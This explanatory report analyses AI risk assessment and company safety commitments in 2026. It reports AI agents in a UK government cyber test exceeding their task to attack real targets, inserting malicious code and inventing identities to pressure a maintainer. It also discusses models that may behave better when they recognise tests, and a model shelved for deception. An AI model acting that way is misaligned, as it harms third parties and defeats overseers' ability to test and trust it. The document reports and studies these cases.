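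When a model passes a test, that proves it has the ability, but when it fails, the testers may simply not have drawn the ability out. This is a problem for developers because many arguments for safety depend on failures. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) based two of its three key claims on the model's weaknesses, namely that it was unreliable at highly complex tasks and poor at deception in them. The same report includes the caveat, "We lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities." The August 2026 report has a similar limitation, that models may be better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes. A model might also do worse in a test than it could, and its low score would look the same as that of a model that lacked the ability.

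Thorough elicitation takes time, and release schedules leave little of it. METR needed 11 weeks for one question about one company, even with the company's cooperation. In about the same time, from mid-July to the end of September, Anthropic released both Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5.

The tests are also becoming less informative. METR's researchers reached this conclusion about public models as well, describing abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure" in the title of a November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Once models score near the top of a test, a developer may turn to weaker evidence, such as its staff's judgments.

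Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, used a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and found that the survey provided little information about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and METR's earlier research had found that people are badly calibrated when they answer such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. But METR's own tests supported the conclusion, and nobody had reported the model automating a key field of research after its release, so METR agreed that the risk was very low.

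### Models that recognise a test

A model shows evaluation awareness when it can tell a test from real use. The clues may be an invented company name or an opportunity to misbehave that seems too convenient. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves in real use.

Suppose a model misbehaves at rate *m* when it takes a situation to be real, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises a share *a* of the tests. Testers will then measure a rate of (1 − *a*)*m*. With *m* at 10% and *a* at 80%, they measure 2%. If the next version recognises 95% of the tests, they measure 0.5% and report that misbehaviour has fallen by three-quarters, although the model still misbehaves 10% of the time in real use. Anthropic lists the possibility that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe" among the limitations of its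 August report.

The best evidence on this problem comes from a July 2026 test that went wrong. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, asked AI agents to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice, and the models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking.

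Some of the agents attacked real targets. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that they tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to press its maintainer into approving the code. The AI Security Institute said no harm resulted. It had run the challenge 122 times with several models, and agents went beyond their task on the live internet in 10 of those runs, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. Nearly all of the misconduct came from Mythos 5. It occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

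The institute investigated further and published its findings in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The researchers replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise, but it attacked just as often. This is evidence against the natural explanation that the model had thought everything it met was part of the simulation, though it may not have believed what the researchers told it. When they asked it separately about such an attack, it often said that attacking would be harmful, so a developer that relied on the model's stated opinions would have been reassured.

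Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were in a test. The attack rate alone cannot show whether they became better behaved, better at recognising tests, or both.

Anthropic published its own account at the same time, based on a close reading of the nine transcripts, and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), written in August about this and other incidents, the company had blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

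Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards, but its assessments had not led anyone to expect that a model would act on these tendencies against strangers in a fifth of its runs. Because the runs lacked safeguards and had an open internet connection, they show less about the model that customers use.

### Safeguards in tests and in daily operation

A developer can release a model with dangerous abilities if its safeguards keep people from using them. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and use classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. Anthropic also confines the agents it uses internally to restricted environments, reviews their code changes and later searches their transcripts for misconduct. Testers attack such safeguards and record how often the attacks succeed.

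The result applies only if the safeguard works in daily operation as it did in the test. A classifier that stops 99% of dangerous requests in a trial can't stop a request that never reaches it. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months, according to the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company then raised its earlier rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

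In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz lists further lapses that the company disclosed. Agents with access to sensitive resources once ran without monitoring or restrictions. Anthropic also trained a production model directly on misaligned behaviour and exposed models' written reasoning to pressure from grading. A model that loses marks for its written reasoning may learn to write something more acceptable, which makes the reasoning less useful for detecting trouble.

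METR's researchers found another weakness when they read Anthropic's internal version of the report. It included examples, missing from the public version, that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

### From the evidence to "low risk"

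The developer then combines its findings into an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic argued that its models probably could not do serious harm covertly, and that the misbehaviour it knew about would cause little harm. It thought it very unlikely that its models had severe and pervasive misalignment it had failed to detect, and thought its safeguards would probably limit the damage in most cases.

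Anthropic supported the claim about undetected misalignment with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how it had trained the current models, and its alignment tests. It judged that each line of evidence alone made such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

Several modest pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they do not share a weakness. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a hidden problem, and each piece of evidence is three times as likely to look good if the model is safe. If four independent pieces all look good, the odds of a hidden problem fall to 1 to 3⁴, or 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. But evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, could mislead testers of both the current models and their predecessors.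 If the four pieces are worth only two independent ones, the odds are 1 to 9, a probability of 10%.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was right. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light because it relied only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

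The reason a risk is rated low matters as much as the rating. Good safeguards may still work on the next model, but a low rating based on a model's lack of ability won't hold as models improve. According to METR, Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, and the tests that would show when they become capable enough to cause a catastrophe have begun to saturate. A conclusion that was right in July could therefore be out of date within months.

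### Who decides, and what the public sees

The people who decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable work for the company that sells the model. By late October, Anthropic had filed to offer its shares to the public. Its leaders also have a principled reason to keep competing. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply in which chief executive Dario Amodei argues that a company can raise the whole industry's standards far more effectively from the frontier. Someone who believes this will expect a delay to harm safety as well as revenue.

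In Anthropic's report, the company's own model, Claude, reviews the misalignment assessment. This review could catch errors of reasoning, but a misaligned model would be a poor judge of its own alignment, and the review doesn't remove the company's stake in the answer.

The developer also decides what to publish. In the acceleration study, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would help anyone trying to do the same, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking most of the reasoning behind METR's published conclusion.

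### Dangers found before release

Risk assessments have nevertheless led companies to act against their immediate commercial interest. In August 2026, OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal tests found large advances in coding and hacking. X-Risk Daily reported in *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) that the model had crossed the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Amodei says that Anthropic has very strong biological safeguards partly because trials of how much its models help people with biology produced concerning results, and that these safeguards were very costly commercially.

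Publishing the results also helps. METR was able to find the miscounted survey answer because Anthropic had set out its argument in enough detail to criticise, and the public learned about the classifier gap from the company's own report.

In most of these successes, testing found a danger, which is what tests do best. A developer's tests can more easily justify holding a model back than releasing it.

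### Poor assessments and an immature science

Anthropic could have avoided some of these failings by surveying more staff, counting the missing answer correctly and finding the classifier gap sooner. An inspector with the power to demand corrections might have made it do these things. Outsiders make mistakes of this kind too. The AI Security Institute gave hacking agents access to the open internet, a practice it has since ended.

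Other limits would apply to any assessor, however honest and well funded. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" and notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made the models safer or just taught them to do well on the benchmarks.

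METR's acceleration study illustrates these limits. METR had no model to sell, and it had extensive internal data and 11 weeks for the work, but its estimates still ranged from little change to nearly three times the earlier pace. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration.

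Cotra concludes that it is premature to speak of auditors "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most of the claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce and publish far more evidence instead. If she is right, having a public authority assess the risks would remove the conflict of interest but would not solve most of the measurement problem.

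A developer that cannot tell whether a model is safe may release it anyway. A regulator with powers like the FDA's could prevent this by withholding approval until the developer had better evidence.

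## How strong are the published commitments, and have companies kept them?

If no regulator can block the release of a dangerous model, the public depends on the developer to make a clear promise to withhold it and to keep that promise even when competitors are less careful.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, graded twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). One criterion is whether the company has stated the most harm it will accept, perhaps in dollars for cyberattacks and in deaths for biological weapons. A company scores 0% on a criterion if its framework does not mention the subject and 100% if it meets the criterion in full. Tentative wording such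 as "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will".

The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI second at 33%. The Emirati company G42 came third with 24%, though SaferAI had helped write its framework. The team also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best of the twelve companies' practices on each criterion.

| Area | Median company | Best company | Every peer's best practice combined |
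|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The right-hand column helps to separate what companies have not done from what nobody knows how to do. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors for decades, and an AI company could appoint them now. Yet the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. In risk analysis, even the combined best practice reaches only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that some of the necessary methods may not exist yet. A law could get companies to fill these roles fairly quickly, but they would still lack any risk-analysis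 methods that have yet to be developed.

Nearly all the frameworks share three weaknesses. Nine companies scored 0% on looking for dangers outside their existing list, and the other three scored at most 10%. No company reached 25% on defining its risk tolerance in terms an outsider could check, since most rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". The median score on measures against losing control of a model was 6%, because companies mostly describe research they intend to do.

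The frameworks are better on procedure, with ten of the twelve companies scoring at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. But the executives who make that decision apply terms the company has left vague, and most promises to pause also contain phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". At OpenAI, an internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can decide without the group.

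Stelling and colleagues graded companies' documents rather than their conduct. A company will therefore score well if it makes good promises and ignores them, and badly if it takes great care but writes little down. Companies also get credit for having a threshold even if it is too high to catch anything. Because the criteria describe what mature industries do, a score of 18% shows how closely a company's documents match those practices and doesn't measure how safe the company is compared with, say, an airline.

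### The Future of Life Institute's grades

A second assessment, the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), examines companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute collected public material on nine companies and sent each of them a questionnaire. The evidence runs up to June 3, 2026, and covers 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts read it and graded each company in each area. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

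| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" here means a company's plans for keeping control of far more capable AI. Mistral, the only EU company on the list, came last despite the EU's binding law.

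The institute is a campaign group, and readers should allow for that. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. It says it publishes the index to put companies' reputations under pressure. Of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger calls the companies' lack of progress "scandalous". In November 2026 the institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, attacked Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's short Swedish report, *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

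Anthropic nevertheless has the index's highest grade, so the institute's quarrel with the company has not obviously distorted the ranking. It is harder to judge whether a C+ is fair, because a panel with different views on AI risk might grade every company higher. The ranking is therefore more informative than the grades. Both assessments put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they differ on the next places. The institute's reviewers placed Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead because its framework contains firmer commitments, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording. Google DeepMind does better when assessors also count work such as its safety research.

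### What companies can show for the 2023 pledges

Neither assessment checks systematically whether companies did what they promised. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) attempted this for the eight pledges of 2023 in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They divided the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as "Does the company run an insider threat detection programme?", and looked for evidence in what each of the sixteen signatories had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

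The sixteen companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest at 13%. The pledge to protect model weights against theft had the lowest average, 17%, and eleven companies scored zero on it.

A zero in these figures means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight pledges called for public reporting. A company may have excellent security but keep the details private because it thinks they would help thieves. It may have given the government information that it has no right to publish. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect. The researchers may also have missed a document, since companies often bury or remove old pages.

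Only Anthropic earned a point on the indicator for insider threats. It may have been the only company with an insider-threat programme, or seven others may have had one without disclosing it. An outsider cannot tell which is true from the scores, because they would be the same in both cases.

Missing public evidence is a stronger sign of a broken commitment when the company promised to publish something or could not keep its promise without publicity. The companies pledged to report their models' limitations and appropriate uses, and Wang and colleagues found that even OpenAI had not done so adequately for its main model. Eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. A secret reward scheme would attract few reports, so those scores probably reflect inaction.

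The scores can also overstate companies' performance. Fourteen companies scored 100% on marking AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. All sixteen earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which they have commercial reasons to advertise. The team also gave credit for a helpful step even when a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes child abuse harder to detect.

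The true rate of compliance could therefore be higher or lower than 53%, and the study cannot show how much of the good conduct would have happened without the pledges. But seventeen months after the first companies signed, nearly half of what the signatories had promised remained unconfirmed, even though a team of outsiders had read hundreds of documents.

### Missed promises and rewritten ones

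A promise to publish something by a set date is much easier to check. The Seoul signatories' safety frameworks were due in February 2025. Stelling and colleagues name six signatories that had not published one at the time of their study: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging two of them, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), to publish a full framework.

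The best-known lapse by a leading American developer is xAI's. In its draft framework, the company had committed to share its test results, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a system card. The draft also set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's scores on hacking tests exceeded those for cyberattacks. In August xAI published the final framework without those thresholds.

The thresholds were meant to let people know in advance when xAI would act, but xAI dropped them about a month after they would first have mattered. The timing does not prove that xAI dropped them because its model had crossed them, and the company could point out that a draft is provisional.

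The final version was weaker in other respects too. In February xAI had committed to having outsiders attack its safeguards, but in August it said only that it "may" give outsiders fuller versions of its publications. It had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, but later said only that it "may" do so.

Google DeepMind made similar changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. In version 2.0, one threshold for AI that speeds up AI research mentioned doubling the 2020 to 2024 pace. Version 3.0 refers instead to "substantially accelerating" progress from historical rates. The company also replaced the names of three internal councils that might review a decision with the phrase "appropriate governance function".

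A company may have good reasons for such edits, such as learning that a number was meaningless or simplifying a document without changing how its staff work. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this but note that neither company explained the changes. Without an explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has corrected a promise or quietly withdrawn it.

Anthropic has been more open about its lapses. In a review of its policy's first year, included in the policy's public history, the company reported that it had completed one round of tests three days late (Anthropic, 2026). It had also left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answered. In one area, its tests were not designed to provide the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk.

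These failings are small, and a less candid company might never have disclosed them. But Anthropic responded to several of them by relaxing the rule. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six and removed the fixed safety margin, on the grounds that nobody could yet estimate one with confidence. Both changes were reasonable, but Anthropic itself decided that the requirements it had missed were too strict.

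### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's policy is a good test of whether a strict promise lasts, because the company introduced its framework before its main competitors and has logged the changes. The first version, from September 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company still committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

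| Version | Main change |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic will pause if its safeguards are not ready for the next level |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three; fewer fixed requirements for how to test |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The main security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause alone; public goals and regular risk reports instead |
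| 3.4, July 2026 | Complete risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff; Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions |

When Anthropic narrowed the security standard in 2025, it argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger was a trick that let many users get around its safeguards. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic made the change in the same month that it first applied the standard and so had to meet it.

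Version 3.0 was a much larger change. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer commits to taking the industry-wide measures on its own. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change.

The company's thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

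Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. It had expected evidence of dangerous capabilities to persuade them to act, after which the strictest safeguards would be a joint effort.

Finally, some of those safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have formally kept its promise by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it said this would have betrayed the policy's intent.

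These reasons rest on an argument about competition in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest safeguards will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

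Critics reply that Anthropic dropped the promise just when keeping it was about to become expensive. The Future of Life Institute wants the company to restore it. One of the institute's reviewers, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The institute also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned their own pledges to pause, which reviewers called moving the goalposts.

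Russell's description is harsher than Anthropic's text, in which the company says it would "strongly consider" a pause in circumstances that the policy does not cover. But considering a pause is a much weaker commitment than promising one. Unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic gave its reasons at length, so outsiders can criticise them. The explanation makes the company more trustworthy as a reporter of its own policy, but it doesn't restore the promise to pause.

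Anthropic's old promise was also weaker than either side tends to suggest. Stelling and colleagues found that in version 2.2 of its policy, the company said it might lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. Anthropic nevertheless describes that policy as applying whatever other developers did.

Anthropic has done several of the things it promised in exchange, such as publishing its August risk report. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October the company met one of its public goals nearly three months early. The goal was to build an automated system at least as good at finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards as the hundreds of outsiders in its reward scheme. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself. So far, it has kept promises to publish and to do research, which require far less sacrifice than stopping work on a model.

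### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as its current policy on December 2. In it, Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until it has matched their precautions. Anthropic does not promise to wait if a rival is close behind and careless.

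A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research, and Anthropic said in November that it had met that threshold. These conditions are therefore no longer hypothetical, but they are hard to satisfy. Amodei wrote the same month that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes a clear lead unlikely. The poor scores for public evidence suggest that Anthropic would also struggle to show that every competitor was safe.

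Other developers also take their competitors into account.

| Framework | How competitors affect the commitment |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | The company may justify a release on the grounds that it adds little risk compared with competitors' models |
| Meta | A threshold applies only if the model "would uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | The company might lower its safeguards if competitors lack equivalent ones |
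| Anthropic, version 3.4 | The company promises to delay only if it is clearly ahead or if all its relevant competitors are demonstrably careful |

Such clauses have a sensible rationale. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a certain poison, a second company protects nobody by withholding the same explanation. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry association, also points out that a company with fixed thresholds could fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards.

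Each company's conduct becomes the standard for the others. Suppose two developers take turns releasing models, and each accepts 10% more risk than the other's latest model poses. Each can truthfully say that it has added little risk. After ten releases, the risk is 2.6 times what it was at the start (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6), and neither company has broken its framework.

### A game between two developers

Game theory helps explain why companies that would all prefer a careful industry may not produce one. Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to be careful or to race. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1, because they run greater risks and neither gains an advantage. If only one races, it wins the market and gets 4, while the careful one gets 0. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

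| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by being careful. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by being careful. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both were careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises to be careful doesn't change the result if A and B can break them freely, because the payoffs stay the same.

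Now suppose that anyone who races pays a penalty of 2.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

If B is careful, A now gets 3 by being careful and 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by being careful and loses 1 by racing. A therefore does better by being careful in both cases. The penalty also protects a careful company, because its rival no longer gains by racing.

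In this example, a company gains an extra 1 by racing, whatever the other company does, so any penalty above 1 is enough if detection is certain. If the penalty is 2 and the chance of detection is *q*, the expected penalty is 2*q*, which exceeds 1 only if *q* is greater than one half. A larger penalty could make up for poor detection, but not if the chance of detection is zero.

Customers, investors and employees, as well as governments, can penalize companies for racing or reward them for taking care. Amodei relies on this effect in his idea of a "race to the top", in which one company sets a good example and its competitors have to follow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. After a few candidates did so, he writes, other companies almost always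 became more interested in the practice.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but doubts it goes far enough. A company at the front encourages others to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safety, and Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. Bad publicity is also a limited penalty. Anthropic's listing went ahead in November although a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared days earlier that the company was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day trading began.

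Repetition offers another way out of the dilemma. Developers meet again with every new model, and each can punish a rival that races by racing in later rounds. Let δ be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a company gives to the next round compared with the present one. If both companies stay careful for ever, each receives a total of 3/(1 − δ). A company that races once and sets off a permanent race receives 4 now and 1 in every later round, or 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Care pays better when

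3/(1 − δ) > 4 + δ/(1 − δ), which means δ > 1/3.

A company therefore needs only moderate patience to stay careful. On this view, voluntary restraint could survive without any law. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors uses similar logic. If B is sure that A will copy whatever it does, B will choose to be careful, because it gets 3 if both are careful and 1 if neither is.

The argument depends on two assumptions that are doubtful in AI. The first is that each company can see what the other is doing, but outsiders could not confirm nearly half of what companies had promised the White House. The second is that companies care about being punished later. A company that expects AI to start building better AI may believe that the first to reach that point will stay ahead for good, and so have little reason to worry about later punishment. Restraint is even harder to sustain with more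 competitors, since one careless company can end it for everyone.

The game is a simplification. Its numbers are invented, real companies can be partly careful, and their leaders may care about safety for its own sake. If the leaders care enough, the payoffs change and the companies do not face the dilemma. How companies behave when restraint hurts their business is the best evidence of whether their leaders care that much.

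### Restraint that cost something

A decision OpenAI made in 2026 counts against the prediction that everyone will race. Reuters reported that September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

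Anthropic had made a comparable decision in April. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear gain in finding them. Anthropic therefore had some basis for its caution, and it gave up sales to the general public while the restriction lasted.

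Both companies resumed releases fairly soon. In June, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If the companies used the time to fix the problems, this is how a safety policy should work, but each company lost only weeks or months of sales and kept its place at the frontier. OpenAI also had a commercial reason for caution, because customers do not want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. The Mythos decision is better evidence of restraint for its own sake, since many customers would have paid for the ability that Anthropic withheld.

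A third case is more striking because it involved no faulty product. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic was prepared to wait longer. The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, many of them from the teams that build its models.

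Investors did not seem to mind the pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, and the price may have risen for other reasons, but the rise does not support the idea that shareholders automatically punish a company for slowing down.

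These cases show that the leading companies sometimes make real sacrifices for safety. Mowshowitz, who has followed Anthropic's decisions closely, agrees that it sometimes makes short-term sacrifices to do the right thing, but adds that at other times it does not. A government that relied on such decisions would need to predict them, and the frameworks are little help with this. Anthropic's clauses on competitors did not clearly require the November delay, and the company could have gone ahead without breaking its policy.

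Amodei's proposals give a rough measure of how far a company will go alone. To slow the process by which AI improves itself, he wants a rule that all frontier developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Without such a rule, Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait.

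## Do prohibited-use policies prevent prohibited uses?

A safety framework covers what a developer does with its own model. After release, much of the harm depends on how other people use the model, and developers try to limit misuse through a prohibited-use policy. The policy prevents harm only if users follow it or the developer stops those who don't.

### What the policies forbid

In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) compared 30 developers' policies as of April 2024 and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of them, and the Emirati Technology Innovation Institute's contained 6.

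| Subject | Policies that named it, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Misinformation or disinformation | 26 |
| Harassment or abuse | 26 |
| Child sexual abuse and other harm to children | 21 |
| Invasion of privacy | 21 |
| Political content | 9 |
| Medical advice | 8 |
| Weapons | 7 |
| Surveillance | 7 |

All 30 policies also banned illegal uses in general, so a developer that left child abuse off its list was not permitting it. The gaps matter more for uses that are often legal, such as designing weapons or tracking people. Klyman suggests that disinformation came top because some developers worry more about politics and their reputation than about harm or legal liability. Twenty-two of the policies also protected the developer's business by barring customers from training other models on the output or building a competing service, three times as many as mentioned weapons.

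The two leading American developers both put new versions of their usage policies into effect in November 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) agree on the worst uses but differ on many others.

| Subject | Anthropic, from November 12 | OpenAI, from November 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No designing, producing or testing weapons, writing targeting software or arming drones | No developing, buying or using weapons |
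| Surveillance | No tracking people without their consent, including by facial recognition or predictive policing | No unauthorised monitoring or profiling, and no real-time biometric identification in public |
| Election campaigns | No deception, such as fake supporters or automated calls that hide their origin | No campaigning or lobbying |
| Medical and legal advice | A qualified person must review it, and the recipient must know that AI was involved | A licensed professional must take part if the advice requires a licence |
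| Sexual content | No explicit content | No sexual violence, non-consensual content or content involving minors |
| National security | Anthropic may agree different restrictions with a government | Only with OpenAI's approval |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's election policies have diverged. Anthropic used to forbid campaigns from aiming personalised messages at voters, but Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that it has dropped the blanket ban. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* still prohibits campaign messaging at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure.

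Developers also rewrite their policies as they discover new kinds of misuse. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that the company had caught state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run networks of fake accounts and invented news sites. Anthropic responded by adding a section on deceptive campaigns, although its policy had already prohibited all of this. Gathering rules that had been scattered across several sections may help an honest marketing agency follow them, but it probably won't stop a propaganda office that was already ignoring them.

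### Who can enforce the contract

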